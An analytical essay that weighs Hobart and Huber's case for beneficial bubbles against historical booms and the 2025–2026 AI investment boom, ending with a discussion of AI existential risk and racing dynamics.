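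Hobart and Huber cite the growth in internet users, from 16 million in 1995 to 300 million by 2000, as evidence of what the dot-com bubble achieved. The number grew about 80% a year, but the figures don't show how many of those people would have come online anyway. They also note that Pets.com failed at selling dog food online and Chewy later succeeded. Chewy's success shows that the idea was sound, but not that Pets.com's failure helped Chewy.

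Stratechery has better examples. In 1999, while racing to beat the browser company Netscape, Microsoft added a feature to Internet Explorer that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. This made it practical to do office work in a browser. The best servers for large websites were so expensive that, from the start, Hotmail ran part of its system on ordinary computers with free software. Yahoo switched to the same approach as it grew, and Google built everything that way. Competition and rapid growth forced companies to solve these problems quickly, and others could copy the solutions after the crash.

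### Telecom fibre had the wrong kind of financing

The fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s don't fit either column of the table. Their builders expected a very different future, in which people would watch video over the internet, but relied heavily on debt. Hobart told McKenzie that he believes more money went into these networks than into the dot-com companies.

A network costs a lot to build and almost nothing to use. If capacity is slightly short, customers bid up the price, but if there is slightly too much, owners will accept almost any payment. Internet traffic was growing fast, but not fast enough to fill the new cables, so prices collapsed and many of the builders went bankrupt. Their bondholders took control and sold the cables, and Google bought some for a tiny fraction of what they had cost. A new owner who pays $5 million for a network that cost $100 million to build can make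 a profit at prices that would have ruined the builder. YouTube and other video services later benefited from this cheap capacity.

The telecom bubble produced something useful despite its debt, but a correct vision of the future didn't prevent a wave of bankruptcies. The debt affected how much financial damage the crash did. What remained would be useful only if people eventually wanted it and it lasted until they did, and fibre could sit unused in the ground for years. The bankruptcies did less harm to the wider economy than the housing crash, probably because bonds usually run for years, so telecom investors didn't have to find new lenders every few days.

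The gain from building early may have been modest. Danny Crichton, who hosted the Lux Capital conversation, said all the fibre was eventually used, but the builders could probably have waited until 2004 or 2005. In that case, the bubble brought the networks forward by about five years, and for much of that time a lot of the capacity sat idle.

### Did the clean-technology bubble work?

In a thesis chapter he wrote with Vincent Giorgis and Sornette, Huber studies the boom in solar power, biofuels and batteries between 2004 and 2008. Venture capitalists raised their yearly investment in renewable energy from $286 million in 2001 to more than $4.1 billion in 2008. An index of renewable-energy shares rose from 395 at the start of 2005 to 1,918 at the end of 2007, then fell to 145 by November 2012.

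The boom ended because Chinese manufacturers sold cheap solar panels, the financial crisis made it harder to raise money, and fracking helped cut the price of American natural gas from $13 to about $3 per million British thermal units within a year. So fracking, a bubble that *Boom* celebrates as a success, helped to end this one.

Huber and his co-authors conclude that the clean-technology bubble lowered costs and made the technologies much less risky for later investors. The cost of solar electricity fell from $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $40 in 2019, and world solar capacity grew from 6 gigawatts in 2006 to 303 in 2016. They also credit the boom with producing Tesla, which showed that a Silicon Valley start-up could become a large carmaker.

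Those figures don't show how much the bubble contributed. Most of the fall in cost came after the crash, and the chapter itself reports that solar panels get about 25% cheaper with each doubling of total output, whoever pays for it. Chinese firms supplied much of that output with their government's support. Some of the bubble's money went into designs that became worthless as costs fell. Solyndra, one of the bubble's best-known companies, had bet on an unusual cylindrical design and failed because ordinary panels became so cheap.

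*Boom* says that good bubbles form around a definite vision, but Huber's thesis describes the clean-technology bubble as a case of "indefinite optimism", the opposite of what Thiel recommends. Investors spread their money over unrelated technologies, often with no clear idea of how to manufacture or sell them. They also assumed that fossil fuel prices would keep rising, the sort of extrapolation Hobart and Huber associate with bad bubbles. The firms did little to create demand for each other's products, and government subsidies provided much of the growth. If this bubble was beneficial anyway, a definite vision may not be necessary for a good bubble.

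Huber acknowledges in his conclusion that the study did not examine the bubble's harms in detail, and that the rush into solar and wind may have drawn money and interest away from nuclear power, which he considers more reliable and efficient. He still judges the bubble beneficial, but nobody can establish a net benefit without measuring the harms. He also calls the cost of renewables "very high", although his chapter puts solar electricity at 28% cheaper than gas. Both statements can be true only if storage and backup for cloudy days add a great deal to the cost.

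### What independent historians found

Goldfarb and Kirsch started with 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a bubble had formed around them, and developed a theory of what made one likely. They then tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. Four conditions raise the chance of a bubble:

- **Uncertainty:** nobody knows which firms will profit from the technology, or how.
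- **Pure plays:** investors can buy shares in firms whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- **Narratives:** a simple, exciting story persuades many people to expect the same future.
- **Novices:** inexperienced investors can easily buy in.

Some of the innovations produced bubbles and others, such as polyester and the laser, did not, so an important technology can arrive without one. The four conditions predict when a bubble will form, but not whether it will do any good. They also apply equally to eToys and Amazon, since both had a thrilling story and no proven way to make money.

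Electric lighting is the most damaging case for Hobart and Huber's thesis, because the same technology came to one city with a bubble and to another without one. In Cleveland, Charles Brush lit a public square with arc lamps in 1879, and local businessmen who knew him financed his company. There was hardly any market for its shares, and no bubble formed. In London, a company formed to use Brush's system became part of a mania in early 1882, when British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in five months. London traders settled their accounts only every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford.

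After the crash, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while New York and Paris were lit. Gas companies had lobbied for the law, so the bubble was not the only cause. But Goldfarb and Kirsch conclude that this inflection bubble set the British industry back, even though the technology changed the world.

The economic historians William Quinn and John Turner compare bubbles across three centuries in *Boom and Bust* (2020). According to the CFA Institute's 2021 review, they chose 12 cases in which prices doubled and then halved within three years, with a substantial effect on the wider economy. They liken a bubble to a fire that needs three things: *marketability*, or how easily people can trade the asset; plentiful money and credit; and speculation, or buying only in the hope of selling at a higher price. A new technology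 or a government policy provides the spark.

Quinn and Turner agree with Hobart and Huber that some bubbles are useful. In *The Bubble Triangle*, their book's opening chapter, they write that bubbles can pay for technology that a fully efficient market would fund less, and mention railways, bicycles, cars, fibre optics and the internet. Their cases also support the warning about debt. The land and property booms in Australia, Japan and the United States all led to banking crises, while the British bicycle mania of the 1890s did not.

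The 1920s boom does not fit this distinction well. Investors were excited about radio, cars and electricity, which did transform daily life, but many bought shares with borrowed money, and the Great Depression followed the crash. Quinn and Turner argue that credit feeds bubbles of every kind. History supports Hobart and Huber on the danger of debt much more clearly than it supports their claim that bubbles with a bold vision avoid it.

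### Can anyone tell the kinds apart in advance?

Huber told Lux Capital that a bubble will probably be destructive if investors expect the future to continue the present, and is more likely to speed up innovation if they expect a break with it. An observer could apply this test before a crash, unlike Quinn and Turner's criteria, which apply only after prices have halved. But the test depends on what people say about the future, and anyone raising money has a reason to promise a transformation.

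Theranos easily passes the test, since both its vision and its financing made it look like part of an inflection bubble. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised to run a full range of blood tests on a tiny drop of blood, which would have been a sharp break with existing medicine, and the company raised most of its money by selling shares. The New Atlantis reviewer objects that an employee who had taken *Boom* to heart might have helped keep up the pretence, hoping that faked results would give the company a few more months to make the technology work. Tyler Shultz, the employee who exposed the fraud, had to trust his own evidence over the group's belief. The reviewer thinks the book could also inspire someone like Shultz, if that person valued its praise of trust and character more than its praise of risk.

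Hobart told Lux Capital that there should be more people like Holmes and Adam Neumann, the founder of the office company WeWork, who raise huge sums for projects that fail completely. He added that he hoped the next Holmes would not be "literally lying about life-saving treatments". But he then defended founders who describe future plans as if they had already happened, and said that some start-ups make early claims to their staff that regulators would regard as securities fraud. He considers this acceptable as long as the company is getting closer to what it claims. Outsiders can't check that if the company is hiding its results, and a patient who relies on a false blood test result is harmed long before the claims come true.

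Fraud is also hardest to detect during a boom, when detecting it matters most. McKenzie pointed out that frauds have to keep growing or be exposed, so a boom hides them until the crash. The telecom boom concealed the accounting fraud at WorldCom, and the energy company Enron reported profits from a deal to supply a video service that did not yet exist.

Investors and regulators can often find out how much borrowers owe, how soon they must repay it and whether the lenders are banks, which is easier than judging in advance whether a vision is true. They can also ask whether the assets would still be useful after ten idle years. Asking these questions would have given them reason to worry about housing in 2006 and some reassurance about fibre in 1999. The answers are more useful for judging how much damage a crash would do than for predicting whether the technology will succeed. The questions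 need to be asked repeatedly, because investors who start with equity may borrow more as prices rise.

### Who pays and who gains

Investors can be right about a new technology and still be ruined. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that shares in RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to a peak of $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Radio succeeded, but even with dividends included, investors who bought at the peak waited about thirty years to break even. By then, in the 1960s, RCA earned most of its money from television.

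The gains from a bubble usually go to people other than those who paid for it. Telecom bondholders lost money, while Google and its users got cheap capacity. Investors lost an estimated $12 billion in the clean-technology bubble, and American taxpayers bore the cost when Solyndra defaulted on $527 million of federal loans. Electricity customers around the world got cheaper solar power. Huber accepts that bubbles can be very risky for individuals, but argues that over a long enough period "the reward can be civilizational". Hobart told Lux Capital that joining a bubble has a lower expected value for the participant and a higher one for society.

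Equity is the fairer way to finance a bubble as well as the safer one, because the losses fall mainly on people who chose the risk, though many of them may not have understood it. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of the industry's investments in the early 1990s, while recent entrants made 40% in 2000. Small investors, trading on their own, knew even less.

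Professional investors can protect themselves by backing many projects and expecting most to fail, but an employee has only one career. Hobart and Huber nonetheless urge people to take more risk with their careers than with their savings, partly because people inside a company have better information than outside investors, and partly because they will keep the memory of trying to change the world even if the company fails. As partners in an investment firm, Hobart and Huber can spread their own bets more widely than the people they encourage. The memory may console an engineer who chose to join a start-up that failed, but not someone who lost a job in 2009 without having invested in housing.

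## Is the AI boom the kind of bubble the book defends?

Hobart and Huber gave AI little space in *Boom*. Hobart told City Journal that this was partly because he saw many other potential bubbles, for example in health care and space. The book does describe staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, who feel they must build powerful AI first in order to build it right. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, saw a similar conviction in November 2025. Some people at these companies believe they are "building God", he wrote, and justify enormous spending on that basis. (Stripe, which owns the book's publisher, now sponsors his newsletter.)

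In late 2024 Hobart told Lux Capital that the United States would soon recover from a failed AI boom. If $600 billion had gone into AI over a couple of years and produced little beyond what already existed, he said, the country would be $600 billion poorer, but it is so rich that "it's a wash after a couple of years." That sum was about 2% of a year's American output. But Hobart counts only the wasted money. The housing crash showed that forced sales and bank failures can cost far more than the original bad investments.

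Hobart described a possible AI bust in more detail in August 2025, in The Diff's *What Would the Aftermath of the AI Bust Look Like?* He argued that nearly every useful general-purpose technology has at some point destroyed a huge amount of capital, but that demand usually kept growing anyway. American electricity use, for example, was back at its 1929 peak by 1935. In his scenario, AI companies find that training bigger models no longer pays, so they use the chips to run existing models instead. The price of using AI then collapses in what he calls the "Great Token Glut" (tokens are the units of text that models process). Investors in AI would lose money, while firms that build products on other companies' models would gain.

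### Who is paying for the boom?

Annual spending has since passed Hobart's $600 billion. In *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) cites a forecast that private AI spending will exceed $700 billion in 2026. As a share of the economy, that is more than the combined peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the interstate highways and two other large American building programmes.

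The AI boom easily meets the book's first test for an inflection bubble, which is that investors bet on a sharp break with the past. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a hostile essay in American Affairs from early 2026, reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" than be late to superintelligence. His willingness to take that risk also fits Huber's definition of a bubble as commitment beyond what a cost–benefit analysis could justify.

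The second test is whether investors use their own money or borrow. *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very critical of AI, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $1 trillion of capital investments between March 2022 and July 2026, while the debt on their balance sheets rose by $307 billion, to $557 billion. Even if all the new debt went into these investments, it covered less than a third of them. The boom therefore began mostly with the companies' own cash, though these figures leave out off-balance-sheet debt.

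That cash is running short. Google's capital spending was recently 43% of its revenue, and *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a projection that the free cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall by about 90% in 2026. *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, an August 2026 article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported Ben Thompson's view that technology companies had exhausted their free cash flow and then the debt markets in about a year. Google had started to issue shares. Thompson worried that the money would run out before AI earned enough to replace it.

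By the book's standard, a bubble becomes safer when companies move from debt to equity. But the companies moved partly because credit had tightened, and they still owe what they had already borrowed. The weakest borrowers are the "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI computing. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, backs some of their obligations in return for commitments to buy computing capacity. If Nvidia guaranteed a quarter of a $10 billion loan and the borrower failed, Nvidia could owe $2.5 billion, probably just as its own sales were falling.

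The AI boom therefore looks most like the telecom boom, which also combined a bold vision with heavy borrowing. The largest companies are much richer than the telecom builders were, so they could survive losses that would ruin a neocloud.

### What would survive a crash?

In November 2025 Ben Thompson was already sure that AI was a bubble, and thought it could still be a good one. His main worry was that so much of the money went on chips. Most big cloud companies spread the cost of chips over five years, which he thought might be generous, whereas railways and fibre lasted for decades. He was more hopeful about power supply and chip factories:

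| Asset | How long it lasts | Uses after an AI crash |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips** | About three to five years, though this is disputed | Running existing AI models cheaply |
| **Data-centre sites and power connections** | 15–20 years, according to Microsoft | Other computing |
| **Power stations** | Decades | Homes, electric cars, aluminium smelters |
| **Chip factories** | Much longer than the chips | Chips for phones, cars and other machines |

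Hobart makes the same point about power, arguing that someone who buys a gas turbine for an AI data centre can sell the electricity to others if AI disappoints. A bankruptcy could make that electricity cheaper, as bankruptcies did with fibre-optic capacity.

*Understanding the LLM Bubble* estimates that a chip really lasts three years. On that view, a $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year, not the $6,000 implied by a five-year life, and companies that assume a longer life overstate their profits. Recent rental prices suggest that three years is too short. Derek Thompson (2026), in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, cites the economist Jason Furman's finding that the cost of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen by more than 50% since December 2025. But the rent rose because computing power was scarce, and a crash would probably end the scarcity.

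Voters may also limit what the boom leaves behind. Thompson and Sharp (2026) report in *2026.46* that almost every local ballot measure against data centres in November 2026 passed or was passing. Texas, which accounts for more than a quarter of the American capacity planned by 2030, elected a governor who had promised to halt construction. If opposition lasts, computing could stay expensive, and the public would not get the kind of cheap surplus that made the telecom crash useful.

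### Two arguments that the boom will fail

In March 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky told Derek Thompson that AI was one of the five or so largest infrastructure bubbles in history. Earlier ones grew out of loose credit, property, new technology or government policy, and he thinks this one combines all four. Each participant can behave sensibly, as when a property developer sees a lease with a giant technology company as very safe. But together they build more than anyone can pay for. About half the railway track that American companies built at the peak of the 19th-century boom was later abandoned, he said, yet railways made up about 62% of the American stock market's value in 1900.

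Kedrosky calls AI an incredibly important technology, and his argument doesn't depend on it being weak. Strong revenue would count against his argument, and early in 2026 revenue surged. Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months after it and OpenAI released better *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Derek Thompson became less confident that AI was a bubble. Ben Thompson reversed his view in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), arguing that demand for computing now justified the spending. Kedrosky replied that revenue growth might slow sharply once most programmers had adopted agents. By November there were signs of slower growth, though it is too early to say whether he was right about the cause.

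*Understanding the LLM Bubble* depends much more on AI's limits. It describes language models as "nothing more than statistical pattern matchers" that can automate only relatively low-value work and won't get much better at solving problems in the near term. That description was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. By December 2025, according to Stratechery, coding agents were correctly finishing tasks that took hours, running the code they wrote and trying again if it failed. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

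The essay's financial prediction, that AI companies couldn't earn enough to cover their costs, has held up better. According to Thompson and Sharp, Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch showed healthy margins on running its models. But competition with other AI companies drove its research spending, which had looked likely to overtake revenue. Such competition can make a company lose money even on an excellent product, because it has to keep building a better one.

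### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about tighter credit, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

A week later Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. By 17 November the company had lost nearly 40% of its October value. In *Obituaries*, Ben Thompson (2026) wrote that Huang's fall marked the end of the AI bubble. Drawing on *Boom* to explain Huang's importance, he called him "a one-person coordination function" who had travelled around Asia persuading reluctant suppliers that the boom was real and that they should expand for it. This is good evidence for the book's account of how bubbles coordinate investment. It also suggests a weakness, because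 expectations that depend heavily on one person can change quickly. But Huang's resignation can't have started the sell-off, because prices were already falling.

Other critics also thought the bubble had burst. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, noted that shares in the software company Oracle had fallen about 61% since September 2025, and expected Nvidia to stop financing the boom. Karpf (2026), in *Is this what the final days of the dotcom boom felt like?*, pointed out that Anthropic's shares started falling right after the largest stock market launch ever.

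Derek Thompson thought that Huang's exit, higher borrowing costs, slower revenue growth and hostile politicians could together end the boom, but he found little resemblance to the dot-com bubble. American share prices had risen about 135% since the end of 2019, and company earnings about 125%. Nvidia traded at less than 13 times its annual earnings, while some dot-com favourites had traded at several hundred times theirs. More than 95% of fibre-optic cable lay unused in the early 2000s, whereas AI chips were scarce.

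The earnings are less reassuring because some of them come from the boom itself. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia recorded $69.2 billion of gains outside their normal business in the first quarter of 2026, which raised total S&P 500 earnings by about 12%. Many of these were paper gains on stakes in AI companies, which would turn into losses if those companies' values fell. Nvidia's profits also depend on its customers continuing to build. If those profits fell by three quarters, a share price of 13 times earnings would become 52 times earnings.

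On 4 December the Nasdaq was at 24,187, close to its level a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The dot-com crash took 77% off the index over two and a half years, so it is too soon to call the AI sell-off a crash on the same scale. Ben Thompson, one of the book's most enthusiastic readers, called AI a bubble in November 2025, denied it in March 2026 and wrote that November that the bubble was over. His two changes of mind in a year suggest that the book's tests are hard to use while a boom is under way.

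### Is stagnation ending?

Building data centres raises GDP, but estimates of how much differ widely. In August 2025, Hobart put growth in AI investment at about 6% of American GDP growth. The following March, Kedrosky put it at 50–80%, depending on the quarter and the source. Neither figure shows that stagnation is ending, because total factor productivity doesn't count growth that comes from extra capital.

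AI's scientific results are the best evidence of a change from stagnation. Besides the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins in 2026 that showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. Huber's thesis relies on counts of discoverers, which could now miss real progress because there is no obvious way to include a proof that a machine found.

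The effect on ordinary businesses is much smaller. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* reported at the end of 2025 that most businesses were not yet seeing meaningful returns. A year later, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

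Returning to the pace of 1948–1973 would mean raising productivity growth from the 0.7% a year of the past two decades to 1.9%. If firms using AI produced a quarter of all output and became 5% more efficient in one year, productivity across the economy would rise by about 1.25%, enough to close the gap for that year. To sustain that pace, those firms would have to repeat the gain every year, or more firms would have to achieve it.

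The official annual productivity figure for 2026 won't appear until 2027, and even a good one would need careful reading. Kedrosky said in March that productivity seemed to be rising for reasons that had "nothing to do with AI". Hobart told City Journal that measured productivity often jumps in the first year of a recession because firms lay off their least productive workers first, so an AI crash could make productivity look better for a while. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so weak results now don't show that AI will fail to end stagnation. So far, though, the evidence of faster progress comes from research and software, not from the economy as a whole.

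### What if the technology itself is dangerous?

Hobart told City Journal that he is "not a huge believer" in existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent collapse, but tries to take them seriously. He said that in the big laboratories, people who want to speed AI up and people who wish they could pause it build the next model together because both want to see what comes next. He offered this as an example of how bubbles unite people with different motives.

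Hobart told Lux Capital that the "actual existential risk" for a modern civilisation is failing to advance. In his example, a country that uses 1% of its oil in the first year and gets 2% more out of each barrel every year can keep its standard of living and never use more than about half the oil. Without those improvements, the oil runs out in 100 years, and people start fighting over what is left. In the same conversation, Huber blamed "very dystopian, very nihilistic" culture for low ambition and recommended more heroic science fiction.

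The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom the interview podcast Keen On America lists among the book's enthusiastic endorsers, goes further than Hobart. In his endorsement, he ranks slow progress as a greater danger than misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Hobart was talking about technological risk in general and didn't compare the two dangers directly.

The main objection is that the book's case for bubbles assumes society can recover from the losses. Investors can lose only what they put in, or what they borrowed, but unsafe AI could harm everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Running several projects at once, which helps when failures are harmless, makes such a catastrophe more likely.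 If each attempt carries an independent 2% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one of ten attempts ends in disaster is about 18%.

Fear of missing out can make each attempt more dangerous too. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other's progress, and a bubble tends to bring about both. Huber told Lux Capital that the only concrete policy recommendation he could draw from the book was "more collective illusion", which is bad advice if the illusion is about safety.

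The best reply Hobart and Huber could make is that staying out of the race may not stop it. If careful people refuse to build AI, less careful people will build it without them, and the boom at least brings worried researchers close enough to notice problems. The book describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who reason this way. But every laboratory can believe it is the careful one, and each then has a reason to hurry.

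Hobart's advice to governments is more cautious than his praise of bubbles. He told Lux Capital that in some fields governments should begin accelerating gradually "and see how fast you can get before there are actually problems." For AI, this works only if the first serious problems are small enough to survive and clear enough to recognise. Companies would also have to slow down when problems appear, which is hard for any one of them to do while its rivals keep going. A limit on all of them would remove that difficulty, and Thompson and Sharp argue that the votes against data centres are starting to impose one. They expect it to help the leading AI companies financially, because each could spend less without falling behind.
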